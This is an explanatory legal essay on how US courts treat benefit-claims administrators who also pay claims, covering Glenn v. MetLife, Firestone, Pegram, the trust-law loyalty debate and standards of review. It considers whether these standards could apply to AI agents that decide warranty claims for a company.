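# How Courts Treat Claims Administrators With a Conflict of Interest, and What That Offers for AI Agents

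## Deciding claims and paying them: the background

A claims administrator is the person or company that decides whether a claim for benefits is valid. In the United States, the company that decides a health, disability or life insurance claim very often also pays it, so it saves money by denying the claim. American law has two bodies of doctrine about this arrangement. One governs how closely federal courts review the administrator's decision, mostly under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the statute that covers most private employers' benefit plans. The other, mostly state law, makes insurers liable for bad faith, which means breaching their duty to treat the people they insure fairly. Both matter beyond insurance now that companies can use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act on their behalf to make decisions about customers' money.

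### Wanda Glenn's claim

The leading case on conflicted administrators concerns Wanda Glenn, who worked for the retailer Sears, Roebuck from 1986 until April 2000. By the end she was a sales manager in the women's department, worked 40 to 50 hours a week and supervised 20 to 30 people. Her heart had stopped in 1989, and doctors had revived her and implanted a defibrillator. In March 2000 her cardiologist, Rajendera Patel, diagnosed severe dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges the heart muscle so that it pumps badly. A month later he wrote that she could not return to any job involving significant physical or psychological stress. Judge Daughtrey (2006) gives the fullest account of these facts in *Glenn v. Metlife*, an opinion for the Sixth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court.

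The Metropolitan Life Insurance Company (MetLife) both decided whether claims under Sears's long-term disability plan for employees were valid and paid the valid ones. The plan expressly gave MetLife discretion in deciding claims. To receive benefits for the first 24 months, an employee had to be unable to do her own job. After that, she had to be unable to do any gainful work suited to her training, education and experience. Glenn applied in June 2000. MetLife accepted that she could not do her own job and began paying benefits after a 140-day waiting period.

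The plan reduced its benefit by what a participant could get from Social Security, the federal programme, and MetLife directed Glenn to a law firm that specialised in Social Security disability claims. The programme pays only people who cannot do any substantial work that exists in the national economy, which is close to the plan's stricter test. The agency turned her down at first. In 2002 an administrative law judge, who hears such appeals inside the agency, found that she could do neither her old job nor any other that existed in significant numbers. The award included back pay. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided her case in 2008, three-quarters of it went to MetLife and the rest, with some additional money, went to the lawyers. Daughtrey writes that MetLife collected $13,502.50.

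The first 24 months ended that September, and MetLife now had to apply the stricter test itself. On August 28, 2002 it told Glenn that her benefits would stop, because her records did not show a heart problem that ruled out full-time sedentary work. In March Patel had ticked "yes" to a question on a MetLife form about whether Glenn could do sedentary work. But in a letter of July 22 he wrote that she should not have to return even to sedentary work, because the stress of working made her heart worse. In its August letter, MetLife relied on the form and mentioned neither Patel's July letter nor the Social Security finding. Glenn appealed within MetLife, and Patel wrote again to say that he had never thought her fit for full-time employment. MetLife sent the file to an outside doctor, who did not examine her and apparently never saw Patel's two letters. The doctor thought she might try a sedentary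 job on a trial basis. MetLife issued its final denial on May 20, 2003.

MetLife gained once from a finding that Glenn could not work, and again from its own finding that she could. This sequence does not prove a scheme. Chief Justice John Roberts, who voted for Glenn, pointed out in a separate opinion that the plan itself required MetLife to help participants apply to Social Security, and to deduct an estimated benefit whether or not they applied. An administrator with no money at stake would have had to do the same. The ticked form was also real evidence for MetLife's finding, and the Social Security judge had not seen it. Glenn's heart function had improved somewhat since she stopped working.

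A federal trial court thought the evidence was good enough to uphold the denial. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and ordered MetLife to restore the benefits from the date they stopped. The Supreme Court affirmed that ruling and held that a company that both judges and pays claims has a conflict of interest. No court found that MetLife had denied the claim to save money. The evidence was open to argument, and a judge reviewing the file years later could not tell how much MetLife's financial stake had affected its decision, though Chief Justice Roberts saw no evidence that it had any effect.

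### Plan, insurer, administrator, fiduciary

Under ERISA, a *plan* is an arrangement for providing benefits, and it can exist without an insurance company. GovInfo's *§ 1002. Definitions*, the official text of the statute's definitions, covers any "plan, fund, or program" that an employer or a union sets up to provide benefits such as medical care or income during disability, "through the purchase of insurance or otherwise". Sears bought insurance from MetLife. An *insurer* takes on the cost of claims in return for a premium, so MetLife paid Glenn's benefits from its own funds.

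Other employers run self-funded plans. In these, the employer pays claims from its own money and bears the risk, though it may hire an insurance company to administer the plan (Congressional Research Service, *ERISA*, 2025). An employee's card can therefore show a large insurer's name even though that company doesn't insure the employee.

The *claims administrator* is whoever decides the claim. ERISA uses "administrator" a little differently, for the person the plan's documents designate or, if they designate no one, usually the employer. That person may leave the claims to somebody else. For someone in Glenn's position, the title matters less than who decides and whose money is at stake. An insurer can both decide and pay, as MetLife did, and so can an employer. An employer can also pay while a hired company decides. That company is spending its client's money, though it may well want to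 keep the client. The *claimant* is the person who asks for the benefit, and the decision binds her unless somebody overturns it.

A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance, is someone the law requires to use a power in another person's interest. Under ERISA, a person is a fiduciary "to the extent" that he or she has discretion over how a plan is run, whatever the job title. A fiduciary must act "solely in the interest of the participants and beneficiaries", for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and meeting the plan's reasonable expenses. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal appeals courts commonly describe these duties as the highest known to the law. Deciding a claim for benefits is a fiduciary act, so MetLife owed Glenn this loyalty when it judged whether she could work.

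MetLife may do the job even though "solely", taken literally, would seem to bar it. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) accepted in *Pegram v. Herdrich* that an ERISA fiduciary may have financial interests adverse to the beneficiaries. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), commenting on a suit over plan investments that allegedly benefited the chipmaker Intel, quotes a court as saying that fiduciaries may "wear different hats". The federal government's lawyers, Clement, Kneedler and colleagues, wrote in *MetLife v. Glenn* that MetLife had a duty to pay claims with merit and a private interest in profit, which denying claims served. ERISA demands undivided loyalty but also permits a decider with divided interests, and in much of the case law courts try to accommodate both.

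### The same conduct under different rules

Glenn could sue under ERISA because her cover came from a private employer. The U.S. Department of Labor's *EBSA Restores $1.4 Billion to Employee Benefit Plans, Participants, and Beneficiaries*, a fact sheet for fiscal 2025, reports that 155 million people are in ERISA plans of all kinds, including pensions. It lists about 2.8 million health plans and 521,000 other welfare plans, the category that includes disability and life insurance benefits. Langbein (2007), in *Trust Law as Regulatory Law*, observed that employers provide most American disability insurance outside Social Security, so ERISA governs it.

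The statute generally does not cover plans that governments and churches run for their own employees, or plans that exist only to comply with workers' compensation, unemployment or disability laws, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ERISA*. It also does not cover policies that people buy for themselves, according to *Employee Retirement Income Security Act* (2025) from the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association. State law governs those policies. Law Journal Newsletters' *Rights of Disability Insurance Claimants Boosted with Decision* (2005) places individual disability policies under state contract law, and many states also hold insurers liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for handling claims in bad faith.

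The same conduct can therefore fall under different law, depending on whether an employer or an individual bought the policy. James Barber had disability cover under a group policy that his employer had bought from the insurer UNUM. In a dispute over his benefits, he brought a claim under a Pennsylvania statute on bad faith by insurers. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ordered the trial court in *Barber v. UNUM* to dismiss that claim because ERISA displaces the state statute. If Barber had bought the policy himself, ERISA would not have blocked the claim. Likewise, if Glenn had held an individual policy with the same wording, the same ticked form and unanswered letters would have led to a suit for breach of contract, perhaps with a bad-faith claim for more than the unpaid benefit, and ERISA's fiduciary duty would not have applied.

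State law also reaches some employer plans more than others. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. States can therefore regulate the policy that an insured plan buys. They cannot use this exception to regulate a self-funded plan, because ERISA forbids them to treat one as an insurer. Two employees with the same illness and the same wording in their benefits booklets may therefore have different protection because one employer bought insurance and the other did not.

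### An agent on the company's side

In law, an *agent* is someone who acts on behalf of another party, the *principal*, and follows its instructions. An *AI agent* is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching records, sending messages or issuing payments, without a person approving each step. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the AI agent to work and sets its instructions. The deployer and the principal are often the same organisation, but they can be different parties, for instance when a firm deploys an assistant that also takes instructions from the firm's customers.

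Suppose a company sells household appliances with a two-year warranty and deploys an AI agent to decide warranty claims. A customer reports that her washing machine has stopped working and uploads the receipt and some photographs. The agent reads the warranty terms, checks the purchase, may ask a question or two, and decides. If it finds a manufacturing fault, it orders a refund, which the company pays. If it finds misuse, it refuses the claim and closes the file. The company is both deployer and principal. The customer is the *affected person*, meaning that the decision binds her but the agent does not work for her.

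The company's claims agent resembles MetLife in that the party that pays claims also controls the decision. But the agent has no money of its own, so any financial interest affecting its decision belongs to the company. There is also no statute like ERISA that makes the company or its agent a fiduciary for the customer. A seller that gives a warranty has to honour the contract, but it does not have to run its claims desk solely in the customer's interest.

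### Serving two parties, and binding an outsider

The warranty case helps to separate two situations that people often confuse. In the first, an agent owes duties to two parties. For example, an estate agent may act for both the seller and the buyer of a house. Both are clients who can demand loyalty, but no price is best for both. In the second, an agent owes loyalty to one party and has power over another. A landlord's manager works for the landlord and decides how much of a tenant's deposit to keep. The tenant is not a client but can still lose money through the manager's decision.

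The two cases are easy to confuse because the house buyer and the tenant may make the same complaint, that the agent was not on their side. The buyer is complaining about broken loyalty, which the estate agent could have avoided by getting both clients' informed consent or by dropping one of them. The manager never owed the tenant loyalty, and disclosing that he worked for the landlord would not help, because the tenant already knew. The tenant can reasonably want only that the manager apply the lease as written, look at the evidence, and allow somebody else to check the result.

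Glenn was at first in a position similar to the tenant's, because Sears had chosen MetLife and she had to live with MetLife's decisions. Congress then passed a statute that entitled her to loyalty from whoever decided her case, even if that party would also have to pay. The customer with the broken washing machine has a contract and whatever protection consumer law adds, but no such right to loyalty, and the company's agent is one that binds an outsider.

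The law on conflicted claims administrators may offer usable standards for AI agents that act for one party while making decisions that bind another. Whether it does depends on how much of that law rests on the duty of loyalty that ERISA imposes, and how much would hold wherever the party that pays a claim also controls the decision on it.

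## What counts as a conflict of interest

In *Glenn*, the U.S. Supreme Court used the Black's Law Dictionary definition of a conflict of interest, a "real or seeming incompatibility" between someone's private interests and their public or fiduciary duties. A *structural conflict* is one that comes from the decider's position, whether or not it affected a decision. MetLife had one as soon as it agreed both to judge and to pay the disability claims of Sears employees, and it would still have had one if it had approved every claim. To find a structural conflict, a court has to know what the decider owes to others and what it stands to gain, but not what anyone was thinking.

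Actual bias is different, because it means that the interest changed the decision. A claims examiner is biased if they believe a cardiologist's letter but leave it out of the file because payouts have been high that quarter. Another examiner with the same employer who overlooks the letter because it arrived in a thick bundle has made an honest error. The claimant receives the same denial either way, and a judge may see the same file. Both examiners work under a structural conflict, and so does a third who reads everything and correctly refuses an invalid claim.

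In their brief in *Glenn*, Clement and the government's other lawyers distinguished between having a conflict and being influenced by it. They took examples from trust law, such as a trustee who will personally inherit whatever is left in the trust. They argued that a court may well ask whether the prospect of inheriting influenced the trustee's choices, but it cannot deny that the conflict exists.

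A conflict between two duties is different from a conflict of interest. For example, a trust might pay income to a widow for life and then pass the capital to her children. Some investments favour her and others favour the children, so even a trustee with no personal stake has to choose. The trustee has a duty to be impartial, which means giving due regard to each beneficiary's interests. *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein 2005) notes that courts have read the same duty into ERISA. A trustee who is also one of the children has a conflict of interest as well as a conflict of duties.

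MetLife did not pay Glenn from a pool shared by Sears employees, so it kept whatever it saved on her claim. Insurers sometimes describe their position as only a conflict of duties. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, argued in a brief in *Glenn* that market and regulatory pressure made administrators decide claims with an eye to the best interests of the plan as a whole. This argument has some force when a plan pays from a fixed pool, because paying an invalid claim then leaves less for everybody else.

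### The Court's argument in *Glenn*

Part III of Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court begins with an employer that both funds a plan and judges the claims. The Court thought this was clearly a conflict of interest, because the employer keeps every dollar it doesn't pay in benefits. Its fiduciary duty may favour paying a borderline claim while its finances favour refusing. Borderline claims matter most because they leave the employer a choice. Refusing a plainly valid claim would also save the employer money, but it would be unlawful.

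Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, was less sure about employers. He agreed that MetLife had a conflict, since an insurer that pays from its own funds profits from each claim it rejects. But at least one federal appeals court had thought that such insurers had a conflict but employers did not, and Scalia would have left the question of employers for a case that depended on it. No justice denied that MetLife had a conflict, and according to Clement and colleagues even MetLife did not really deny it. It argued instead that courts should give the conflict no weight.

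MetLife first argued that an employer that sets up a plan knows who will judge the claims and who will pay them, so it has implicitly approved the arrangement. The Court answered with trust law, which it had used since *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989) to fill gaps in ERISA. A settlor, the person who creates a trust, may knowingly appoint a trustee with a conflict, but a judge who later reviews the trustee's decisions must still take the conflict into account.

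This seems right, and the argument is stronger for employee benefits. A parent who appoints one child as trustee is at least giving away their own property and usually knows the child, whereas Sears approved an arrangement that would bind Glenn. Scalia drew nearly the opposite inference from approval. He argued that if a conflicted fiduciary makes an informed and reasonable decision, a court should presume that the fiduciary suppressed his selfish interest, as the settlor expected. But that is a presumption about how conflicted people behave, and it assumes that there was a selfish interest to suppress.

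MetLife also argued that the Court should not follow trust law where doing so would defeat ERISA's purposes, for example by leading employers to stop offering benefits. The Court replied that it had no reason, "empirical or otherwise", to expect any serious effect of that kind. It cited no study either way. It added that Congress's wish to give employees more protection outweighed MetLife's concerns.

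### Why an insurer and not a steelmaker?

The question is harder when the administrator is a professional insurer. As the Court put MetLife's case, an insurer sets its premiums to cover the claims it expects to pay, so an individual claim does not come out of its own pocket to the same extent as it would for an employer. Claims handling is also part of what an insurer sells, and customers and regulators may punish an insurer that handles claims with bias. A manufacturer can make more money in the short run by using poor steel, and a lawyer can bill more hours by working slowly. MetLife's argument is that insurers should be treated as no more suspect than these other businesses.

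The Court acknowledged that insurers differ from employers but still found a conflict "for ERISA purposes". It gave three reasons, some stronger than others.

One reason is that an employer buys disability cover for other people, so it may care more about a low premium than about accurate decisions on claims. The Court cited Langbein's observation that employees rarely take part in negotiating a plan. The employer's own conflict can therefore affect which insurer it chooses. This seriously weakens MetLife's argument, because market discipline works only if the people harmed by bad decisions, or someone who cares about them, can switch insurers. An employer has some reason to care, since it wants contented staff, but few employees will ever make a long-term disability claim, and those who do have usually stopped working.

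Another reason is that ERISA holds insurers to a higher standard than the market does. It requires loyalty to participants and a "full and fair review" of denied claims, and it lets claimants challenge individual denials in court. A steelmaker owes its customers what the contract and the general law require, but it does not have to make steel solely in their interest. Under the dictionary definition, this difference nearly settles the matter, because the steelmaker has no fiduciary duty that its private interest could be incompatible with. But the difference does not exclude lawyers, who do owe loyalty to their clients. A lawyer who bills by the hour has a conflict under the Court's own definition, and the Court would have answered MetLife better by admitting it.

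The last reason is that a court can recognise the conflict in every case and still treat it as less serious where an insurer has good incentives. That makes the finding cheaper for insurers, but it is no evidence that the conflict exists. (How much a conflict should count was the subject of Part IV, on which the justices split.)

None of these replies directly addresses MetLife's point about premiums. Clement and colleagues had an answer from the Third Circuit, which observed in one decision that an insurer pays claims from the same fund that yields its profits. Once the insurer has collected the year's premium, refusing a $50,000 claim leaves it $50,000 better off, before counting any lawsuits or damage to its reputation. If payouts are high, the insurer may be able to charge more next year, which weakens the incentive to refuse claims but doesn't reverse it.

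Of the two main replies, the point about shopping also applies much more widely. It would hold for any service that one party buys and another has to accept, while the point about higher standards depends on a statute that creates a duty of loyalty.

### One fiduciary, two hats

Congress took ERISA's "solely in the interest" duty (29 U.S.C. § 1104) from trust law, where it is very strict. A traditional trustee may not even take a position in which they would benefit from breaking the duty.

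ERISA is looser, and the main authority for this is a case about a ruptured appendix. Cynthia Herdrich had health cover through her husband's employer from Carle, a health maintenance organisation (HMO) owned by its doctors. An HMO takes a fixed fee for each patient and provides whatever care the contract promises. One of Carle's doctor-owners, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass of six by eight centimetres in Herdrich's abdomen. Pegram had her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a Carle facility more than 50 miles away rather than ordering one at a local hospital. Herdrich's appendix burst during the wait, and she won $35,000 for malpractice. She also sued under ERISA, claiming that Carle breached its duty of loyalty just by paying its doctor-owners a share of the year's profit, which grew when they provided less care.

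The U.S. Supreme Court in *Pegram et al. v. Herdrich* (2000) unanimously rejected the ERISA claim, but later courts have used its general account of loyalty. A traditional trustee characteristically acts only as a fiduciary when dealing with a beneficiary. An ERISA fiduciary may also have a business role, but must act in one role at a time, and must act as a fiduciary when making fiduciary decisions. An employer can therefore dismiss a worker for reasons unrelated to the plan, or amend the plan to make its benefits less generous, even though both acts hurt people to whom it owes loyalty as a fiduciary. So a court first asks whether the defendant was performing a fiduciary function when it took the challenged action, and only then asks about loyalty.

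Under *Pegram*, MetLife could consider profit when it priced the Sears policy but not when it decided whether Glenn could work. That rule of conduct is clear enough, but it is less convincing as a description of how a company works, because MetLife still gains from denying a claim whichever role it is acting in. The managers who judge claims may also have to explain what those claims cost. *Pegram* requires a fiduciary to ignore the company's financial interest but provides no way to check that it did.

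*Pegram* held that Congress had not meant to make HMOs fiduciaries for decisions that mix medical judgement with coverage, as Dr. Pegram's decision to wait did. It did not hold that Carle's pay scheme was harmless. Every HMO has to give its doctors some inducement to ration care, while doctors who charge for each service are tempted to provide too much. The justices worried that if the inducement alone were a breach, for-profit HMOs could not exist, and they thought the choice to abolish them belonged to Congress. The Court did not decide what would follow if a company simply refused to cover an undisputed case of appendicitis.

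### Sole interest or best interest

If the law tolerates this many fiduciaries with divided loyalties, perhaps "solely" is the wrong word. Langbein, a Yale law professor and a leading authority on trusts, argued this in 2005 about trust law in general. He criticized the "no further inquiry" rule, under which a beneficiary can cancel a trustee's purchase of a house from the trust without showing that the price was unfair. The court will not look at the merits, even if the trust lost nothing or came out ahead.

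Langbein thought the reasons for the rule no longer applied. When it took shape, around two centuries ago, the courts that supervised trusts were bad at finding facts, and a trustee could easily hide wrongdoing in the accounts. Modern procedure, record-keeping and disclosure have largely solved both problems. The rule has also gained many exceptions. Banks may deposit trust money with themselves, and American trustees may charge reasonable fees, even though those fees reduce what the beneficiaries receive. When a trustee asks a court to approve a conflicted transaction in advance, the judge considers whether it is in the beneficiary's best interest, and Langbein wanted to make that the general test. A conflicted transaction would still be presumed invalid, but the trustee could save it by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiaries' best interest.

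His most persuasive example is a dentist who tells a patient that a tooth needs a thousand-dollar gold crown, and who will profit from supplying it. The law relies on malpractice suits, licensing and reputation to control this conflict. It could remove the conflict by making the patient go to a second dentist for the work, but the extra visits and fees would cost patients more than the occasional unnecessary crown. He also cites the Sears car-repair centres that investigators caught selling unneeded repairs in 1992. He accepted that some conflicts deserve a flat ban, such as an athlete betting on the team's own games or a lawyer acting for both sides of a lawsuit, but he did not think the ordinary trustee's conflict was one of them.

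Melanie Leslie, another scholar of trust law, replied in "In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule", William & Mary Law Review, *Volume 47 (2005-2006), Issue 2* (2005). The case for strictness is that trustees are harder to monitor than company directors, whose shareholders can follow the share price and sell if they are unhappy. A trust has no share price, and its beneficiaries are often stuck with the trustee and badly placed to notice self-dealing, let alone prove it. A bright-line rule helps them because anyone can tell whether the trustee bought trust property. Each exception makes the rule less clear and weakens the sense among trustees that self-dealing is unacceptable. Langbein counted the lawyers who draw up trusts as a safeguard, but Leslie feared that they would curry favour with banks that could send them more work.

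Legislators have moved closer to Langbein's position. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for agents who manage another person's property, provides that an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because the agent also benefits. A commentator on the legal site JD Supra thinks the provision weakens the fiduciary principle.

Neither side's rule fits benefit claims very well, though. Applied literally, "no further inquiry" would let a claimant cancel any denial by an insurer that pays its own claims, even if she were in perfect health. Langbein's defence suits transactions from which both sides can gain, like the dentist's crown. When MetLife refuses a claim, there is usually no mutual gain, because it saves what the claimant loses. The only question is whether the plan entitled her to the money.

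The burden of proof in Langbein's proposal could carry over. Under his rule, the party with the conflict has to justify the transaction. In *Glenn*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to create any special burden-of-proof rule for administrators that also pay claims. So although ERISA uses the stricter rule's wording, "solely in the interest", its claimants have less protection in this respect than Langbein's supposedly softer rule would give a trust beneficiary.

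### Administrators and doctors who do not pay the claims

An administrator that decides claims but doesn't pay them may have no conflict of interest. Marc Roggenkamp wanted surgery to replace two discs in his spine with artificial ones. He was covered by the medical plan of the bank Morgan Stanley, which funded the benefits, while the insurer Cigna decided the claims. Cigna refused to authorise the operation. The Ninth Circuit held in *Marc Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026) that Cigna had no conflict of interest, because Roggenkamp could not show that it both decided eligibility and paid the benefits. He had complained of delays, of denial letters that repeated the same conclusory language, and of a Cigna reviewer who interrupted his doctor on the telephone, but the court said none of this demonstrated a *financial* conflict. The ruling, issued on June 5, 2026, does not set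 a precedent.

Roggenkamp still won on other grounds. Cigna's letters had cited only an internal policy that excluded the operation as experimental. The governing plan document had no such blanket exclusion, and Cigna had never applied the document's own definition of "experimental". The court found an abuse of discretion and ordered Cigna to reconsider the claim under that definition. Cigna had handled the claim badly without a recognised conflict, so a poor decision should not be treated as proof of one.

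The judges did not discuss how Morgan Stanley paid Cigna. If it was a flat fee for each employee, Cigna would gain nothing directly by refusing one operation, and the Ninth Circuit's answer looks sensible. Cigna would still have a weaker, more diffuse reason to be strict, because it would want Morgan Stanley to renew the contract and Morgan Stanley bears the cost of every approval. This is the point from *Glenn* that an employer may shop for whoever keeps its costs down. Whether this amounts to a structural conflict depends on what the client rewards. If Morgan Stanley renewed on accuracy, there would be little to worry about. The Ninth Circuit required the claimant to produce evidence of a financial conflict, so proof that a client had threatened to leave over high payouts might have made a difference, but Roggenkamp offered nothing like that.

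A share of savings is much easier to classify. If an administrator keeps 20 per cent of whatever it saves the plan, refusing a $10,000 claim earns it $2,000. It clearly has a structural conflict under the definition in *Glenn*, because its income rises with each denial. A test based only on whether the same party decides and pays claims would miss this conflict, since the administrator pays none. In a footnote to *Pegram*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed a similar case, a hypothetical plan that pays administrators a bonus for denying benefits to every tenth beneficiary. The justices thought an employer might lawfully design such a plan, since deciding what a plan contains is a business decision. But an administrator who took the bonus would find it hard to show undivided attention to the beneficiaries.

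The doctor who reviews files for insurers is the most awkward of these cases. Suppose the doctor earns the same fee whatever the report concludes, and the insurer makes the final decision. If most of the doctor's income comes from two or three insurers, a run of reports in favour of claimants might still mean fewer files next year. Leslie had the same suspicion about lawyers and banks. Langbein answered that repeated dealings also create reputations, and an insurer that wants accurate reports will go back to a doctor who writes them. Both effects are possible, and the contract will not show which is stronger. A claimant would need to know how much of the doctor's work came from the insurer, how often the reports favoured denial, and what happened to doctors whose reports did not. Even then, the doctor's income might not explain a bad report. The doctor who reviewed Glenn's file for MetLife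 apparently never saw her cardiologist's two most important letters, and a reviewer with no financial stake could have made the same mistake with the same file.

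## When courts defer to the administrator, and when they stop

A judge can review a denied claim in two ways. In *de novo review*, the judge decides the question without giving any weight to the administrator's decision. In *deferential review*, the judge overturns the decision only for abuse of discretion, for example because it was unreasonable, so a judge who would have paid the claim may still have to uphold the denial. Many opinions call this the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which means much the same in benefit cases. ERISA does not specify which standard applies, so courts use the rule from *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989).

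### The default and the exception

In 1980 the tyre company Firestone sold the five plants of its Plastics Division to Occidental Petroleum. Most of the division's about 500 salaried employees kept the same jobs at the same pay, but six asked Firestone for termination pay, which its plan promised to anyone released "because of a reduction in workforce". Firestone answered that selling a business was not a reduction in workforce. Firestone administered the plan and would have paid the benefits from its own money. It also had no claims procedure, because it hadn't known that ERISA covered the plan.

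Most federal courts at the time asked only whether such a refusal was arbitrary or capricious. They had borrowed that test from an older labour statute, which let unions and employers run pension funds jointly but did not provide for court review of the trustees' decisions. Courts had used the test partly so they could hear those disputes at all. Because ERISA expressly lets participants sue, the U.S. Supreme Court saw no need for the test for that purpose. It turned instead to trust law, the source of much of ERISA's language.

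Under trust law, a court defers to a trustee's reasonable interpretation of doubtful terms if the trust document gives the trustee the power to settle their meaning. Otherwise the court interprets the document itself, as it would a contract. The Supreme Court applied the same rule to ERISA, so courts review an administrator's decision de novo unless the plan gives the administrator discretion to decide who is eligible or to interpret the plan's terms. Firestone's plan did not grant that discretion, so courts owed no deference to the company's interpretation of "reduction in workforce."

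Firestone argued that interpreting a plan is discretionary by nature, and that ERISA defines a fiduciary as someone with discretion. The Court replied that having some discretion does not make every decision discretionary. It also pointed out that before ERISA, courts had read benefit plans much like other contracts. Firestone's rule would have left employees with less protection than they had before ERISA, which is hard to reconcile with the statute's purpose of protecting them.

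The appeals court had also favoured de novo review, but because it doubted that an employer spending its own money would be impartial. The Supreme Court declined to rely on that reason. Its default of de novo review applies whether or not the administrator has a conflict. A conflicted administrator can still get deferential review if the plan grants discretion, though the conflict then counts as a factor. The standard of review therefore depends mainly on the plan's wording, which the employer or its insurer can change. Wording that grants discretion is called a *discretionary clause*. *Chevron's Retirement and ERISA's Future* (Wells, 2026), a student comment in the Administrative Law Review, says deferential review has become dominant where plans have such a clause.

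### One severance clause in two courts

Occidental bought Anadarko Petroleum in 2019. Anadarko's severance plan covered employees who resigned because their duties had been "materially and adversely diminished" after a takeover. David Hoff had been running a $450 million gas plant project with more than 300 people. When it finished, he was given projects with fewer than 25 people and a budget of $600,000, along with a support role answering routine engineering questions. He resigned and claimed severance. The company refused because his job title and written duties were unchanged, the gas plant had been unusually large, and the smaller assignments were temporary.

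In *Hoff v. Anadarko Petroleum Corp. Change of Control Severance Plan* (2025), the plan gave the company's committee discretion to interpret "ambiguous, unclear or implied (but omitted) terms". Neither side had argued that the clause on diminished duties was ambiguous, so the Tenth Circuit reviewed the denial de novo, without deferring to the committee, and Hoff won. The judges called the company's arguments "fair" but rejected them because an employer could otherwise avoid paying severance by taking away an employee's duties without changing the job description. A fair argument is often enough under deferential review, so Hoff might have lost under that standard, although the company's own guidance would have helped him. The guidance gave a drop from ten subordinates to one as an example of a material change, and Hoff's drop was steeper.

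Brad Miller, who had worked at Anadarko for about 35 years, lost under deferential review. In *Miller v. Anadarko Petroleum Corporation Change of Control Severance Plan*, Jones (2026) reasoned for the Fifth Circuit that deciding whether a change is "material" takes comparison and judgement, so the term was ambiguous and the committee had discretion to apply it. Miller complained, among other things, that he had lost authority over relationships with trade associations. His old supervisor called these key business relationships, but his new one said they were immaterial to his role.

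The court only had to decide whether the committee's choice had a rational connection to the evidence and was supported by "substantial evidence", which the court defined as "more than a scintilla, less than a preponderance". A court can therefore uphold a denial even when the evidence, on balance, favours the claimant. A judge reviewing the case de novo would have had to decide which supervisor was right, and Miller might have won that point.

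The two men had lost different duties, so their cases do not prove that the standard decided either result. But the Southern District of Texas (2025), the trial court in *Miller*, had already observed that the two circuits read the same plan language differently and reached different results on similar claims. The Tenth Circuit relied on the fact that the parties had not argued that the clause was ambiguous, so the two circuits disagree about the law a little less than their results suggest. Still, if every term that calls for judgement is ambiguous, the plan's limit on the committee's discretion has very little effect.

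### Why defer to a private company?

The U.S. Supreme Court gave its fullest defence of deference in *Conkright v. Frommert* (2010), a dispute over pensions at Xerox. The Court reasoned that employers do not have to offer benefits and may offer fewer if lawsuits make the cost unpredictable. It said that deference encourages people to settle disputes within the plan, lets the employer rely on the administrator's expertise, and keeps the plan's meaning the same for employees in different states. In the Anadarko cases, courts read the same plan differently, but they disagreed about the clause that was supposed to prevent such differences.

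Expertise is a better reason for deference in some cases than in others. An insurer's doctors may well know more than a judge about whether a patient needs hospital care. Firestone's managers had no comparable advantage in reading the phrase "reduction in workforce", and they had not known which statute governed their plan.

Another argument for deference is that administrators decide far more claims than judges could rehear. In *Glenn*, the Supreme Court was unwilling to adopt a rule that might bring de novo review to most denials. But judges see only the denials that lead to lawsuits, and de novo review need not mean a full trial. In the Fourth Circuit, for instance, the judge normally considers only the evidence that the administrator had. Reading that file takes about as much work under de novo review as under deferential review. In *Firestone*, the company's supporters warned that better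 odds might encourage more claimants to sue. The Court thought this threat too weak to outweigh the case for de novo review, and added that nothing stopped the parties from "agreeing upon a narrower standard".

Employees hardly agree to this deference. The employer writes the plan, or buys a policy that an insurer wrote, and the employee gets a booklet. So the party that gains from deference has often drafted the clause that secures it. Langbein pressed this objection in his 2007 article on trust law and ERISA. Someone who creates an ordinary trust is giving property away, and grants the trustee discretion to carry out the gift, but an insurer that reserves discretion for itself is protecting its own decisions from challenge by the people ERISA was meant to protect. Langbein thought a regulatory statute should not allow this.

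Consent is a weak reason for deference when the administrator also pays the claims, so the case for deference then has to rest on expertise and cost. A defender of the clause can argue that employees receive the plan as a whole, and that the clause may make it cheaper or more generous. That argument assumes that someone on the employees' side notices the clause and gets something in return.

### Bans, missed deadlines and honest mistakes

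Some states have banned the clause from insurance policies. Montana's insurance commissioner, John Morrison, refused to approve policies that contained one, and the Standard Insurance Company sued, arguing that ERISA overrode the ban. The Ninth Circuit upheld the ban in *Standard Insurance v. Morrison* (2009) because ERISA leaves states free to regulate insurance. The court also rejected Standard's argument that the ban interfered with ERISA's own system for resolving claims, since a claimant without the clause gets de novo review, the default under *Firestone*.

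More than twenty states now ban or restrict discretionary clauses. These rules do not apply to self-funded plans, so an employer that pays claims with its own money, as Firestone did, can keep a clause that its state forbids insurers to use.

An administrator with a valid clause can also lose deference by failing to decide in time. Heather Cogdell, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, stopped working because of long COVID. Reliance Standard, the insurer that ran MITRE's disability plan, denied her claim, and she filed an internal appeal on August 15, 2023. Federal rules gave Reliance 45 days to decide it, or up to 90 if special circumstances required an extension. A Reliance nurse had reviewed the new records by August 23, but Reliance then did nothing for 27 days. In an internal note, Reliance attributed the need for an extension to "late appeal referral", but in its letter to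 Cogdell it said it needed an independent doctor's review. She sued on October 3. Reliance denied the appeal on October 26, which was 72 days after she filed it.

The Fourth Circuit ruled for Cogdell on March 3, 2026, in *Heather Cogdell v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company* (available on FindLaw). The court held that a doctor's review is a routine part of such appeals, not a special circumstance, so Reliance had only 45 days to decide. It also read *Firestone* to require both that the plan grant discretion and that the administrator actually exercise it. A late decision did not count as an exercise of discretion, because neither the plan nor the regulations let Reliance take that long. The trial judge was therefore right to decide the claim afresh, and Cogdell kept an award of $210,769.49 in unpaid benefits, plus interest. The judge had also declined to consider two medical reports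 from Reliance because Cogdell received them only after her claim counted as denied.

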